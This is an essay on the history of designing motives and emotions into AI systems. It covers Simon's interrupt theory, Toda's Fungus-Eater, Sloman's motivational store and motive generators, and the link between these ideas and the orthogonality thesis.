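# Motives and emotions as parts of a robot's design: the 1981 argument, its sources, and the separation of intelligence from goals

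## How early programs treated goals, and what critics found missing

Research on artificial intelligence began in the 1950s with programs that worked on one problem at a time. People and animals, by contrast, have many needs and wishes at once, little time for any of them, and surroundings that change without warning. From the 1960s to the 1990s, a small number of psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists asked what parts a mind, human or machine, would need to cope with these conditions. They treated motives, and in some cases emotions, as things that a design could explain. The best-known result, Sloman and Croucher's six-page conference paper *Why Robots Will Have Emotions* (1981), traced emotions to the way motives, beliefs and perceptions interact.

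Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, was one of the founders of AI and shared the 1975 Turing Award with his collaborator Allen Newell. Aaron Sloman is a philosopher who turned to AI at the University of Sussex and moved to Birmingham in 1991. The 1981 paper, which he wrote with Monica Croucher, came out of Sussex. Ten years later, Sloman and his student Luc Beaudoin planned a new study of motives in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991). They took their basic assumptions from Simon's 1967 paper, Sloman's 1978 book and the paper with Croucher.

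### One goal at the top

*Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958), dated 30 December 1958, described one of the first programs meant for problems of many kinds, which became known as the General Problem Solver (GPS). The user supplied a starting point, a target and a list of permitted operations. In an early application, the starting point and the target were two formulas of symbolic logic, and the operations were rules for rewriting formulas. GPS compared the two formulas, picked out a difference between them and searched for a rule that removes differences of that kind. Often the rule did not fit the formula as it stood, so GPS set itself the subgoal of changing the formula until the rule fit, and then returned to the earlier problem. It worked on such a subgoal only because solving it would help with the problem one level up.

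Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, gave a more everyday example, a program for walking to the 1400 block of an American street. It uses two smaller programs. The first, for walking the length of a block, consists of stepping with the left foot, stepping with the right, and checking whether the block has ended, then repeating these steps if it hasn't. The second is for crossing an intersection. The main program runs the first and then the second, and repeats both until the walker has reached the 1400 block. A walker who starts at the near end of the 1200 block goes through this sequence twice, because the first crossing leads only to the 1300 block.

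Programmers call such smaller programs subroutines. An interpreter, the part of the system that executes instructions, works down from the main program through the subroutines until it reaches a step simple enough to carry out at once. It records its place at every level, so that when a block ends it can return to the main program and continue with the crossing.

Every action this walker takes can be traced back to the main program. Its left foot moves because the one-block program requires it, and the one-block program runs because the main program called it. Simon wrote that a system organised this way is likely to show "considerable single-mindedness and unity of purpose." The walker will also pass a mailbox while carrying an unposted letter, because no line of the program deals with letters. A programmer could add a line about letters or make the crossing routine check for cars, but the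 walker would then check for cars only at crossings, and each addition would cover only a case the programmer had thought of.

Simon started from so rigid a scheme partly because he took the human nervous system to be basically a serial processor, one that does only a few things at a time. He defined "at a time" as an interval of about a tenth of a second, roughly what the simplest reflex takes, and supposed that thinking affects only about seven familiar items in that interval. Memorising one pair of unrelated nonsense syllables can take thirty seconds, and not much else goes on meanwhile. He also had an engineering argument. If two components run side by side and each uses results that the other has stored, each needs some way to tell how fresh those results are, and the more often they exchange results, the tighter the timing has to be. Something must keep them in step, and Simon held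 that it would itself work serially.

That is a fair argument for having a coordinator, but it doesn't show that a machine can have only one goal, since a serial machine can work toward one goal in the morning and another in the afternoon. Simon distinguished these two points, and his later proposals depend on the distinction.

### Neisser's three objections

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser published an article in *Science* called "The Imitation of Man by Machine." In a passage that Simon quotes, Neisser listed three features of human thought that he found in no existing or planned program. Human thinking takes place within a long process of growth and contributes to it. It begins closely tied to emotions and feelings and never entirely loses that tie. Almost everything people do, including thinking, serves several motives at once.

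Neisser knew the machines well. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, an article for the business magazine *Fortune*, named him and the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge as researchers at MIT, and Simon called Neisser's views on simulation "perceptive and informed." The objections were serious mainly because Simon and his colleagues offered their programs as theories of how people think. A theory of human thinking that includes no feelings and only one aim leaves out a good part of its subject, even though an engineer can ignore feelings when building a calculating machine.

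Simon conceded nearly all of the criticism. He wrote that emotions played almost no role in existing simulations, that development played a small one, and that most of the programs seemed to have a single top-level goal. He thought these differences would be conspicuous even if they were only differences of degree. He left development to another paper and set out to answer the other two objections, partly with a mechanism that lets urgent needs interrupt whatever the system is doing. To illustrate mixed motives, he described a speaker who attends both to what he is saying and to his listeners' faces and postures. The speaker wants to inform them, and may also be trying to impress them or earn their love with the same sentences.

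Simon defended the programs on one point, arguing that a goal is seldom a single thing. A hungry gentleman wants food that is cooked and honestly obtained, and he wants to eat it with a knife and fork in a dinner jacket. One could call the dinner jacket the goal just as well as the food. Chess programs of the time already applied several criteria when choosing a move, including the safety and development of the pieces, control of the centre and the opponent's freedom to move. If existing models looked single-minded, Simon thought, this was largely because their programmers had made the criteria too simple, not because the models lacked some basic mechanism.

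The defence works fairly well for the speaker, whose several aims all bear on the choice of the next sentence, but much less well for the letter and the mailbox. Extra criteria determine what counts as a good way of doing the present task. Posting the letter is a different task, which the person should remember on seeing a mailbox, and no list of conditions on walking to the 1400 block will produce that reminder. Simon recognised this gap. He noted that hunger, fear or a sudden movement can interrupt human behaviour without being related to the goals then in control.

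Some critics thought no such repair could succeed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) argued that the attempt to analyse intelligent behaviour in the language of digital computers systematically excludes fundamental features of human thought. If he was right, better programs of the same kind would not help. Neisser held that anyone who expects machines to think as people do has misunderstood human thought. But his three points describe things missing from particular programs, so a programmer can use them as a specification.

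In a foreword available online as the Cogsweb Project's *'Noncognitive' States and Processes*, Sloman wrote that one of the standard objections to AI is that programs tend to get one top-level goal, to which everything else is subservient, while people have wishes, fears, principles and ambitions that can affect even how they see an object or understand a sentence. He called the objection "correct and important", and it led him to ask what sorts of processes can produce new motives, how a system should represent them, what selects a motive for action, and how one motive, such as a fear, should affect the attempt to satisfy another.

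### Starting from the parts

These are questions about architecture, meaning the kinds of parts a mind or program has, what each does, and how they pass information and control to one another. *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* (Sloman, 2002) defines a machine's architecture by the number and types of its interacting components and by what they contribute to the abilities of the whole. *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (Sloman, 2004) adds the connections between components and the forms in which they hold information. The parts need not be physical. A chess program has components that do distinct jobs, but each need not correspond to a fixed region of the computer, and the same program can run on very different hardware.

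Simon's walking program also has an architecture, though a very simple one, in which control passes down from the top and back up. Sloman (1978), in his book *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy*, argued that a mind need not be organized this way. Reading someone's handwriting is part of understanding the sentences on the page, but understanding the sentences is also part of reading the handwriting, so each ability is part of the other. Unlike physical objects, two programs can contain each other, in the sense that each can call the other, provided that the calls eventually end.

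An investigator who takes the designer's approach to emotion or desire first asks what an agent has to be able to do, then what parts would enable it to do so, and only then what states can arise when those parts run together. The usual approach is to define the word and then look for instances. Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996), in *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes*, describe the designer's approach as a method for investigating mechanisms that can generate mental phenomena in humans, other animals or robots. The design may run on a computer or exist only on paper.

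Sloman hopes that an account of a mind's parts will do for words like "fear" what atomic theory did for chemistry. People had talked about iron and water long before anyone knew what atoms were made of. The theory kept those notions, made them more precise and added new ones, such as isotopes. Sloman says the comparison fails at one point, because matter has a single architecture and minds have many. A flea's awareness is very different from that of the chimpanzee it bites. A wish for revenge on one individual for a particular act, dormant for years and then active again, requires machinery for storing and representing information that many species lack.

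The approach also does not assume that the agent is rational. Sloman contrasts it with the "intentional stance" of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who explains behaviour by supposing that an agent does what is rational given its beliefs and desires. Sloman points out that insects and microbes have parts that serve functions without any rationality.

In the 1978 book, Sloman applies the method to ordinary words such as "notice," "surprised" and "careless," asking what a system must contain before they can be true of it. An agent with a single purpose can fail at it, but it is hard to see how the agent could be careless of anything else, because nothing else matters to it. Sloman concluded that an intelligent system must be able to act on many purposes or motives. While busy with one action, it must also be able to notice things it was not looking for, and to suspend, change or abandon what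 it is doing. It must be able to search its resources for something that meets a need, perhaps in an unforeseen way, and to relate the effects of an action to motives other than the one behind it. A person who posts a letter while walking somewhere else needs most of these abilities.

The method has two weaknesses. The first is that very different designs can behave alike. Sloman allows that a system that cannot plan may match one that can, if evolution or training has given it enough ready-made responses, although it will need far more storage. Behaviour alone therefore cannot confirm a proposed architecture, and much of the argument has to rest on which designs could meet the requirements within realistic limits. The second weakness is that a mind is easier to sketch than to build. Sloman admitted that his 1978 description would not have given a team of experienced programmers enough to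 work from.

These designers use "motive" to mean a specification, held inside an agent, of something for the agent to do, achieve, keep or prevent. The unposted letter gives rise to a motive just as hunger does, and a motive need not involve any feeling. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to another. A program's top-level goal is not quite the same thing. Simon's program has no reason for reaching the 1400 block, because its programmer put nothing above that goal, but a person walks there to see a friend or a dentist. Intelligence here means skill at finding and carrying out effective ways to achieve whatever goals an agent has, including in situations that no one foresaw.

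In GPS the goal was separate from the skill. Users changed the problem, and the machinery for reducing differences stayed the same. Much later, philosophers made a general claim of this kind, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. The separation is harder to see in an agent with many motives, some of which its own mechanisms produce as it runs. How far did the researchers who treated goals as parts of a design anticipate the orthogonality thesis, and where do their theories differ from it?

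## Ending a goal and interrupting it

Neisser had complained that programs had one motive and no emotions. Simon began his reply by asking when a program should stop, because a machine that does one thing at a time can't begin a second task until something ends the first. Simon's walker stops at the 1400 block because its program tests whether it has arrived, but few goals have such a clear end. A chess player, for example, can't keep searching until checkmate turns up.

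### Four ways to stop

A program may stop because it has fully achieved its goal, for instance by finding a proof of a theorem or a move that gives checkmate. It may stop at a result that is good enough, such as a plan that will earn a certain profit or a move that wins at least a pawn. Simon called this satisficing. The program may also run out of time, and then perhaps take the best option found so far, or it may have tried every method on its list without success. Simon called these last two tests impatience and discouragement. The names suggest moods, but a programmer can implement the tests with just a clock and a list of methods.

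Chess programs already used tests for when to stop pursuing a goal, and a designer can combine several. A program might look for a move that wins a pawn, settle for the best move it has found after three minutes, and stop sooner if all its methods fail. Without such a test, a serial machine could run forever trying to prove a statement that has no proof.

The list omits the case where a goal becomes pointless while the agent is still working on it. Beaudoin and Sloman gave the example of an agent trying to save a baby who has just died. Simon's clock or list would eventually end the effort, after some waste, but the agent ought to drop the goal at once, along with any actions that served only that goal. To do so, it needs a record of which actions serve which motives. This record matters most in an agent with several independent motives, because one action may serve two of them and should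 continue when only one has lapsed.

### Taking turns

Once goals can end, a serial machine can pursue many of them, one after another. In Simon's scheme, a need such as hunger creates a goal. If the person is idle, the program for finding food starts immediately. Otherwise, the goal waits in a queue until the current program ends.

The queue works if satisfying all the needs takes, on average, only a small fraction of the available time, and if each goal arises well before it becomes vital. Hunger, for example, must start a search for food early enough, given how much food the body can store and how long the search usually takes. A fixed timetable can replace the queue for needs that recur regularly, such as sleep. Simon thought adults use both methods constantly, and for far more than their biological needs.

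A single goal can also contain several criteria, as with the gentleman who dresses for dinner. In a footnote to that example, Simon granted that satisfying hunger is in some sense more fundamental than wearing the jacket, and that the criteria may change with the situation. He was considering only the short run, in which the program has to determine whether it may stop. But a starving gentleman would presumably eat without his jacket. A list of equal criteria can't explain why he gives up the jacket before the food, so something outside the list has to rank them.

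None of this requires emotion. Simon used the word "motivation" simply for whatever controls attention at a given time.

### When a need cannot wait

A queue is adequate in an environment where new goals can wait without much harm. The book chapter *Emotions and desires as interrupts*, a recent restatement of Simon's theory, gives the example of someone planning dinner on the walk home when a car speeds toward them. With a pure queue, the walker would have to finish planning dinner before jumping aside. The chapter also explains that constantly reconsidering everything wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent that keeps switching plans finishes none of them. The agent has to commit to one plan but still be able to interrupt it.

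Simon set two requirements for a system that can interrupt what it is doing. First, part of it must check, continuously or nearly so, for conditions that call for a change of activity. He allowed that a single processor could do this by switching very rapidly between the checking and the main task, so the requirement need not conflict with his claim that the mind works serially. Second, the checking process must be able to stop the main program and set it aside. The system may return to that program later or abandon it.

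EPAM, a program that modelled how people learn by rote, already had a modest form of interruption. In the experiments it simulated, syllables appeared one after another on a rotating drum. When the drum turned, EPAM broke off learning the old syllable and attended to the new one.

Simon distinguished three sources of urgent need in people:

- events in the surroundings, such as a loud noise that warns of danger
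- the body's supplies, when one of them is running low
- associations in memory, as when a thought sets off anxiety although nothing nearby has changed

He proposed that each bodily drive, such as hunger or thirst, grows stronger with the hours since the person last satisfied it. Drives generally grow faster when the body can store less of what it needs. When a drive reaches its threshold, the need becomes urgent and interrupts whatever the person is doing.

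In a made-up example, a surveyor starts at 8 a.m. on a job that needs ten hours of measuring, and grows steadily thirstier and hungrier.

| | Thirst | Hunger |
|---|---|---|
| Level at 8 a.m. | 10 | 20 |
| Rise per hour | 10 | 5 |
| Threshold for interrupting | 60 | 60 |
| Level at which the surveyor collapses | 90 | 100 |

The time until a need interrupts is the distance to its threshold divided by its hourly rise. For thirst this is (60 − 10) / 10, or five hours, and for hunger (60 − 20) / 5, or eight. Hunger is the stronger drive at 8 a.m., but thirst equals it by 10 and interrupts the work at 1 p.m. The surveyor spends fifteen minutes drinking, which returns thirst to zero. Hunger interrupts for forty-five minutes at 4 p.m. The job ends at 7 p.m., an hour late and just before thirst would have interrupted again.

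With only a queue, the surveyor would have tried to work straight through to 6 p.m. Hunger would have reached 70 by then, which is unpleasant but safe. Thirst would have reached 90 at 4 p.m., and the surveyor would have collapsed with two hours of work left.

The threshold also has to leave time for finding water. Thirst takes three hours to climb from 60 to 90, so if the nearest well is four hours away, the alarm comes too late and the threshold should be 50 or lower. Simon's rule does not cover the case where both drives reach their thresholds at the same moment. Later designers addressed this problem with a measure of how strongly each motive attracts attention.

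### When interruptions help and when they harm

Simon followed the psychologist Donald Hebb in holding that emotional stimuli interrupt behaviour more often than they disrupt it. A trained soldier who hears approaching aircraft drops what he is doing and begins a long, orderly series of actions. Some such responses are inborn and others are learned.

A stimulus that is both intense and persistent interrupts the original activity and starts a response. It then interrupts the response too, so the person never gets far enough with any one program to deal with the cause. *Emotions and desires as interrupts* gives the example of a person who can think of nothing except a pain and so can't work out how to relieve it.

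Practice can reduce interruptions in two ways. A beginner on a bicycle who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to attend to the road, but a skilled cyclist seldom needs to because keeping balance has become part of the program for talking while riding. Practice also improves the response to each interruption. An experienced rider makes a small correction after a wobble and carries on, whereas a beginner often overcorrects, which causes another wobble and another interruption. Simon concluded that emotion is mainly associated with urgent needs that arise unexpectedly in unfamiliar circumstances.

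Learning can also go wrong. If a person fails to meet the need that interrupted them, the painful result may make their next response hastier and worse. Simon pointed out that the classic experimental methods for producing neurosis require subjects to respond too quickly.

Simon argued that social life is so full of emotion because other people are the most active and unpredictable part of anyone's surroundings. A growing child learns to read more signs in other people's behaviour, and each new sign can interrupt what the child is doing. The child also learns to predict what people will do, as an experienced salesman does with customers, which makes interruptions rarer. These two kinds of learning work against each other, and Simon admitted that his theory made no definite prediction about their combined effect. Common observation suggested to him that social emotion grows through adolescence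 and then slowly declines. The theory is compatible with both this pattern and its reverse, so the pattern offers it little support.

Simon's remarks on rats are easier to test. A hungry rat searching a maze for food can also learn where it will get an electric shock, because the shock interrupts the search and draws the rat's attention. Simon predicted that a hungrier rat would be less sensitive to such interruptions and would learn less from them. He cited no experiment that tested exactly this, but he thought existing studies of learning without reward broadly agreed with his account. The prediction also complicates his threshold rule. The surveyor's thirst interrupts when it reaches 60, whatever the surveyor is doing, but the rat's hunger makes it harder for anything else to interrupt. A system that behaves like the rat needs a threshold that varies with the current task. Later designers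 called this a filter.

### How much of emotion is interruption

Simon listed three effects of a sudden, intense stimulus. It disturbs the brain's electrical rhythms, arouses the autonomic nervous system (which controls heartbeat and other bodily functions), and produces feelings that people can report. He took the brain effect to be the interruption itself, in which a new set of goals replaces the old one. He held that bodily arousal results from this change, since animals still show normal emotional behaviour after extensive damage to the connections between the brain and the autonomic system. He assumed that feelings come from sensing the arousal.

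Simon worked only on the first link in this chain and largely ignored arousal and feelings. He also excluded some emotions. Intense emotion while listening to music arouses the body without any interruption, and he wrote that his theory probably didn't account for it. He thought the word "emotion" covered a variety of phenomena that might involve different mechanisms.

In his conclusion he goes further than these reservations allow and writes of "an interruption mechanism, that is, emotion". As a definition, this is too broad. EPAM had an interruption mechanism, triggered when the drum turned, but nobody would call it emotional. Hunger also interrupts, yet *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions* (Oatley and Johnson-Laird, 1987) does not count it as an emotion.

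The definition is also incomplete. Oatley and Johnson-Laird, two psychologists who built on Simon's theory, described someone watching television alone in an empty house who hears a door open. The fright interrupts the viewing, but the person stays wary afterwards, and moods in general can outlast the events that caused them. They proposed that an emotion replaces one priority with another and keeps the new one in place until the person satisfies or abandons it. In their scheme, happiness arises when the parts of a plan are succeeding and leads the person to continue with the plan, so this kind of happiness interrupts nothing. Simon's mechanism accounts well for how a fright begins, but less well for what fear is like an hour later or why people feel pleased.

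The larger approach, which starts from what an agent needs when it has limited resources and many changing motives, lasted better than the definition. Sloman wrote in an online post that this approach, the key idea of his paper with Croucher, was already in Simon's writings.

### Setting the threshold: Toda's Fungus-Eater

Simon didn't explain how high a threshold should be. *Emotions and desires as interrupts* uses a burglar alarm to show why no single threshold is right for every situation. If the designer rewards the alarm only for catching burglars, the best setting makes it ring at the slightest hint of one and wake the household every night, whereas an overwhelming penalty for false alarms would keep it silent even during a burglary. The right compromise depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which differs between people and places.

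The Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda had invented an imaginary robot, the Fungus-Eater, for which one could calculate such settings. He introduced it in the 1962 article "The Design of a Fungus-Eater", and *The Theory and an Experiment on a Simple Fungus-Eater Game* (Toda and Miyamae, 1967) described a simplified version. The robot works alone on the planet Taros, where its sole purpose is to mine as much uranium as possible. It gets its energy from wild fungi, and if it runs out of energy, it stops for good. Survival is not one of its goals, so it would accept an early end if that meant more uranium in total. It has no feelings, but most of the time it behaves as if it were anxious to stay alive, because it can collect more uranium if it keeps moving.

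In the simplest game, the robot uses one unit of energy for each stretch of ground. With probability *p*, a stretch offers a choice between a piece of uranium on one path and a fungus on the other, and each fungus supplies *a* units of energy. A robot that eats a fungus gives up one piece of uranium but can travel *a* more stretches, which offer on average *p* × *a* more chances to take uranium. If *p* × *a* is less than one, the robot should always take the uranium. If it is more than one, a robot that knows how long it can last should eat until it has enough energy to reach the end, and then take only uranium.

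Toda and Miyamae had students at Hokkaido University play the game with *a* set at 3. The students started with 15 units of energy and didn't know when play would stop. When *p* was 0.5, they chose fungus much less often once they had more than about five units, and many individual players seemed to follow a fixed threshold. When *p* was 0.3, the product of *a* and *p* was 0.9, so they should have ignored fungus altogether, but they kept eating it. Toda and Miyamae suspected that the students found it dull to run out early and watch the others play.

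They then found that the best strategy for a game with the same chance of ending at every step is a constant threshold. They had not yet calculated what chance of ending would make five units the best threshold. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that people use thresholds in such situations, but weaker evidence that they choose good ones.

Toda later developed a theory of emotion as well. *Robotics and Emotion* (Pfeifer, Ishiguro and colleagues, 2012) illustrates his view with a person exploring an ancient wilderness, whom fear causes to stop exploring and look for an escape. Fear's role here is close to that of Simon's interrupt. The simple Fungus-Eater differs from Simon's human being in the source of its needs. It eats only so that it can collect uranium, so its threshold for eating follows from its one final goal and the conditions on Taros. The surveyor's thirst doesn't derive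 from surveying, so it would interrupt a holiday just as readily.

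## Storing motives and generating new ones

Suppose a surveyor gets thirsty, owes a friend a letter and refuses to falsify a measurement. Unlike the Fungus-Eater, the surveyor has several aims that don't follow from one another, and some may stay inactive for weeks. Simon put such goals in a queue. Sloman proposed a more elaborate arrangement, the motivational store, in the sixth chapter of his 1978 book. The chapter began as an Edinburgh University memo in 1972.

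### What the store holds

When the agent decides what to do, it consults a store of purposes, smaller purposes that serve them, preferences, plans, limits on its own actions, and descriptions of situations to avoid. These items work in different ways. "Measure the north field today" describes a result, and the surveyor can cross it off once the field is measured. "Never falsify a reading" permanently rules out certain actions. "Work in the shade where possible" matters only when the surveyor can choose where to stand.

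Sloman wanted the agent to hold these items in a notation that it could read. A mind can also leave motives implicit in its decision procedures, but it will then have more trouble finding out why it acts as it does. He did not ask for one special notation, and some motives might look like plain statements of fact. "Jumping off objects is dangerous," for example, will guide action as long as the agent has a procedure that finds the sentence at the right moment. Luck and d'Inverno (1998), in *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, report a similar point from another of Sloman's papers, that something is a motive because of its role in processing, not its form.

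A program that works through subgoals, as GPS did, can keep its goals on a stack, where it adds each new goal to the top and can reach only the top one. Suppose a woman wants to post a letter. She needs a stamp, so she needs coins, so she starts searching her coat. If a neighbour then offered a stamp, a program in her place that could read only the top goal would go on searching for coins. Sloman warned against picturing the motivational store as a stack, because every item in it has to be within reach, including those the agent is doing nothing about.

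Besides access to the purpose of posting a letter, an agent needs a way to connect that purpose with the sight of a mailbox. Sloman proposed a monitor for this, a process that runs alongside the agent's other activities and compares each new belief with its unfulfilled purposes, or at least the most important ones. The monitor would match "There is a mailbox here" with "post the letter" even if the walker had been thinking about something else for the last mile. This is roughly the mechanism that Simon's walking program lacked.

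The comparison has to be crude because it runs on everything the agent notices, so it will miss many connections. Mailboxes are easy to match to a motive, but Sloman also gives the harder case of a person who needs a screwdriver and sees a table knife. Someone who is also looking for cutlery is more likely to pick out the knife, but must still work out that the shape of its blade suits the slot of a screw. That takes the agent's full problem-solving ability, which it can't apply to every object in the room. Sloman concluded that any large system of this kind will overlook things, however fast its computer.

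Many of an agent's stored motives are inactive at any given time. The agent may have only just formed a purpose, or had no chance to act on it. A purpose may also be conditional, like an intention to close the windows if it rains, or a moral principle may override it. Someone who observed only the agent's behaviour could not tell that many of these motives existed.

### Rules of thumb in place of utility

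Sloman thought that a mind that has to act quickly in a complicated world would need a very large set of rules of thumb, with further rules for choosing among them and settling conflicts. These rules need not tend overall to maximise any single quantity, whereas economists often describe a rational agent as one that maximises utility, a number that measures how much the agent values each outcome. He also complained that game theory describes people choosing between complete alternatives but leaves out how they construct them. In his design, the agent may compare options at several points while still building a plan.

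Sensible rules can fail to maximise anything. In a made-up example, a man cares about his health, his friends and his work, and he ranks three ways of spending a free evening separately for each.

| | Health | Friends | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go swimming | best | worst | middle |
| Have dinner with friends | middle | best | worst |
| Finish a report | worst | middle | best |

His rule is to compare two options and take the one that does better on most counts. Swimming beats dinner because it is better for his health and leaves some time for work. Dinner beats the report on health and friends, but the report beats swimming on friends and work. His choices can't maximise utility, because swimming would need a higher number than dinner, dinner a higher number than the report, and the report a higher number than swimming, which is impossible.

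Sloman's claim was about what a mind has to contain. An economist may reasonably advise the man to find a better rule, since he could spend the whole evening changing his mind, but that advice doesn't affect the claim. If the man compares the first two options that occur to him and then leaves the house, the rule works well enough, and he may never learn that it can lead him back to an option he has already rejected.

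Beaudoin and Sloman believed that people do have circular preferences. They argued that if a person could measure all goals on one scale of goodness, then whenever A ranked above B and B above C, A would also rank above C. They held that human preferences break this rule because some concerns have no common measure. A person may be able to say how much one goal would help her health and how much another would help her friendships, without being able to subtract one figure from the other. But the lack of a common measure is not enough to produce a circle. Someone who can't compare health with friendship might always put health first, and that person's choices would be consistent.

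They also pointed out that an agent can act on a consideration without assigning it a number. Their example is an administrator who will not tolerate unjustified discrimination, and who opposes or amends any committee proposal found to involve it. The administrator only has to recognise the discrimination and respond to it, although one could say that the norm has an infinite value.

### Keeping track of reasons

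Sloman's 1978 design includes a process-purpose index, which records the activities that serve each purpose. The index shows an agent what to stop when a goal becomes pointless. It is also useful when things turn out better than planned.

Suppose a woman is walking to the bakery. She has also been trying to invite her friend Anna to supper, and she has a book of Anna's to return.

| What she is doing | Why |
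|---|---|
| Walking to the bakery | to buy bread |
| Waiting for Anna to call back | to invite Anna |
| Going to Anna's house this afternoon | to invite Anna; to return the book |

Anna happens to be in the bakery, and the woman invites her right away. Her walk to buy bread has served a different purpose. She looks up everything else she was doing in order to invite Anna and finds two entries. She can stop waiting for the call, which had no other purpose. She should still go to Anna's house, because the visit was also for returning the book, which is at home. Without the second column, she would either keep waiting for a call she no longer needs or cancel a visit she still needs to make.

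The agent has to revise the index whenever it starts, changes or ends an activity, and whenever an activity turns out to serve an unintended purpose. The entries refer to particular activities, not to the skills behind them. Sloman gives the example of a person who plays two games of chess at once and follows the same strategy in both. If one opponent makes a move that defeats the strategy, the player must abandon it in that game and continue it in the other, so the index needs a separate entry for each game. Sloman put more permanent knowledge, such as what the strategy is generally good for, in a separate catalogue of resources.

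The agent has to be able to search the catalogue for a means to a given purpose. It also has to be able to look up the other effects of a given means, because a method that serves one purpose may help with others or ruin them. An agent with one simple goal would have much less use for the second kind of search.

Sloman suggested that faults in updating the index might account for some pathological states. Luck and d'Inverno quote his remark that a subgoal sometimes "comes to be valued as an end" when the agent has lost the information about its reason. For example, a man might start saving money to buy a house, give up the idea of the house, and carry on saving for the rest of his life because his index has lost the reason for it.

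### Mechanisms that produce motives

Most new purposes come from old ones. Someone who wants to go to Liverpool but has no route will acquire the purpose of finding one. If the search fails, Sloman's agent can put "find a plan" into its store of motives and wait for something relevant to turn up. It also stores unanswered questions. After a failure, the agent may want to know whether it had bad luck or used a bad method, which may lead it to experiment. Sloman thought that infants could hardly learn as much as they do without a strong drive of this kind, and he called it paradoxical that people use the word "play" for the most important human activity.

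Other motives do not come from any earlier purpose. A woman reading a newspaper hears a child crying in the next room and wants to comfort it, though she had no plan that required this. Sloman calls the source of such a wish a motive generator, a mechanism that produces new motives when its triggering conditions occur. Here, the sound of crying triggers a wish to comfort this particular child now. The wish disappears when the child is calm, but the generator remains and will produce another wish the next time she hears a child crying.

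A motive comparator ranks motives. The woman's comparator might be a rule that distressed children come before newspapers. It doesn't produce a wish to do anything, and it is not needed when she has only one motive. Sloman calls both generators and comparators second-order because they operate on motives, whereas first-order motives specify what the agent is to do or bring about.

The date of this distinction is uncertain. The online text of the 1978 book has a parenthesis that distinguishes goals and desires from second-order "motive-generators or motive comparators", such as attitudes, policies and preferences. But the parenthesis may be a later addition, because Sloman revised the text after 2001 and notes that some of the changes are unmarked. The index of the printed edition also lists utility and a store of motives, but has no entry for generators or comparators. The term "motive generator"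 was in use by 1981, when Sloman and Croucher wrote in the abstract of their paper that triggering a motive generator can disturb processes produced by other motives.

Naming a generator is much easier than specifying one. Luck and d'Inverno give the example of greed, which may lead someone to form the goal of robbing a bank. The goal is a specific state of affairs to bring about, while greed is a lasting trait that supplies the reason for it. This distinction is useful, but a programmer would still need to know which situations trigger greed and which goals it can produce. *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior* makes a similar criticism of psychologists who explain behaviour by an achievement motive or a desire for status. It argues that such high-level motives do not directly influence complex behaviour, but emerge from underlying mental computations or are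 a way in which people interpret those computations. A proposed generator avoids this criticism only if someone can specify its triggers and the goals it produces well enough to predict what the agent will want.

An agent can also acquire new generators of motives. A student nurse at first checks a patient's drip because an instructor tells her to. After some years, the sight of an empty drip anywhere on the ward makes her want to change it. Some mechanism in her must have built this new generator out of her training, and one could call that mechanism a generator of generators. Its effect is slower and wider than that of an ordinary generator, because it leaves her open to a whole class of future wishes, most of them about patients she has not met. An agent with such a mechanism can develop kinds of motive it did not start with, so its designer would need to know its history to say what it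 now wants.

### Motives that serve nothing else

Beaudoin and Sloman report that Sloman, in a 1987 paper, called motives non-derivative if, like final goals, they serve no other motive. The term covers bodily needs and much else. The 1991 proposal mentions aesthetic and moral preferences, attitudes to other people and political ideals as things that can matter to people in themselves.

They concluded that no single top-level goal can explain human behaviour, because people have several underived motives. If one goal explained all the others, removing it would remove them too. The Fungus-Eater, for example, would have no reason to eat without its interest in uranium. The surveyor has no such goal, since he would still get thirsty if he lost his job, and would still want to write to his friend if he never got thirsty.

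Joining the surveyor's motives together does not restore a single top goal. "Finish the job, stay fed and watered, answer his friend's letter and never falsify a reading" is still a list, and none of its items is there because it helps to achieve the whole. The list also gives no guidance when he has time for only the job or the letter. And if he hears a child crying in a ditch, a generator adds a new motive, so the supposed top goal has to change.

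A more ambitious proposal is that all these motives serve a single reward that the surveyor never mentions, such as pleasure or relief. On this view, he writes to his friend because he expects to feel better for it, and he helps the child because leaving the child there would distress him. If so, his apparently underived motives are derived from a desire for that reward.

### Acting without an expected reward

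Sloman (2009), in *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation*, a four-page note in an American Philosophical Association newsletter, argued that motives need not be backed by expected rewards. He granted that knowledge and reasoning alone produce no action, which is one way of reading Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions, and that something must also select what the agent is to do. But the selecting mechanism may simply be part of the agent's architecture and need not predict a benefit. His design for such an agent has four steps.

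1. The agent copies what it perceives into a store of beliefs.
2. Another mechanism copies some of the beliefs into a store of desires.
3. A selector takes one desire and passes it to a planner.
4. The planner finds actions that would make the desired state true, and the agent carries them out.

Suppose a household robot built this way sees a ball on a mat and records "the ball is on the mat" as a belief. The second mechanism happens to copy this sentence into the store of desires. The robot does nothing about it at first, because the desire is already satisfied. Later, a cat knocks the ball under a chair. The robot updates its belief, but the desire stays the same. When the selector picks that desire, the planner works out how to reach the ball, grip it and carry it back to the mat, and the robot does so.

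The same sentence served first as a belief and then as a desire. The only difference was which store held it and which mechanisms read that store. The robot never estimated how good it would be to have the ball on the mat or compared this with leaving it under the chair, and it has no component that could make the estimate. The copied sentence is still a motive in the sense that these designers use.

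The mechanism has no purpose in this robot, but Sloman explains that animals might have mechanisms of the same general kind because evolution can select for them. Suppose that some ancestral animals had a generator that made them want to handle unfamiliar objects. If those animals learned more about their surroundings and so left more offspring, the generator would spread. A young animal that inherits it wants to handle an unfamiliar object without needing to know that this will benefit it. The benefit explains why the species has the generator, but it plays no part in the animal's own processing. Similarly, a blink protects the eye without the animal predicting what dust would do.

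In his 1978 book, Sloman also argued that an agent must sometimes select its purposes automatically, because if it had to decide how to make every decision, it would never finish deciding. This supports the idea that some motives simply arise. It is not evidence against selection by reward, though, since a mechanism that always picks the option with the highest expected reward is just as automatic.

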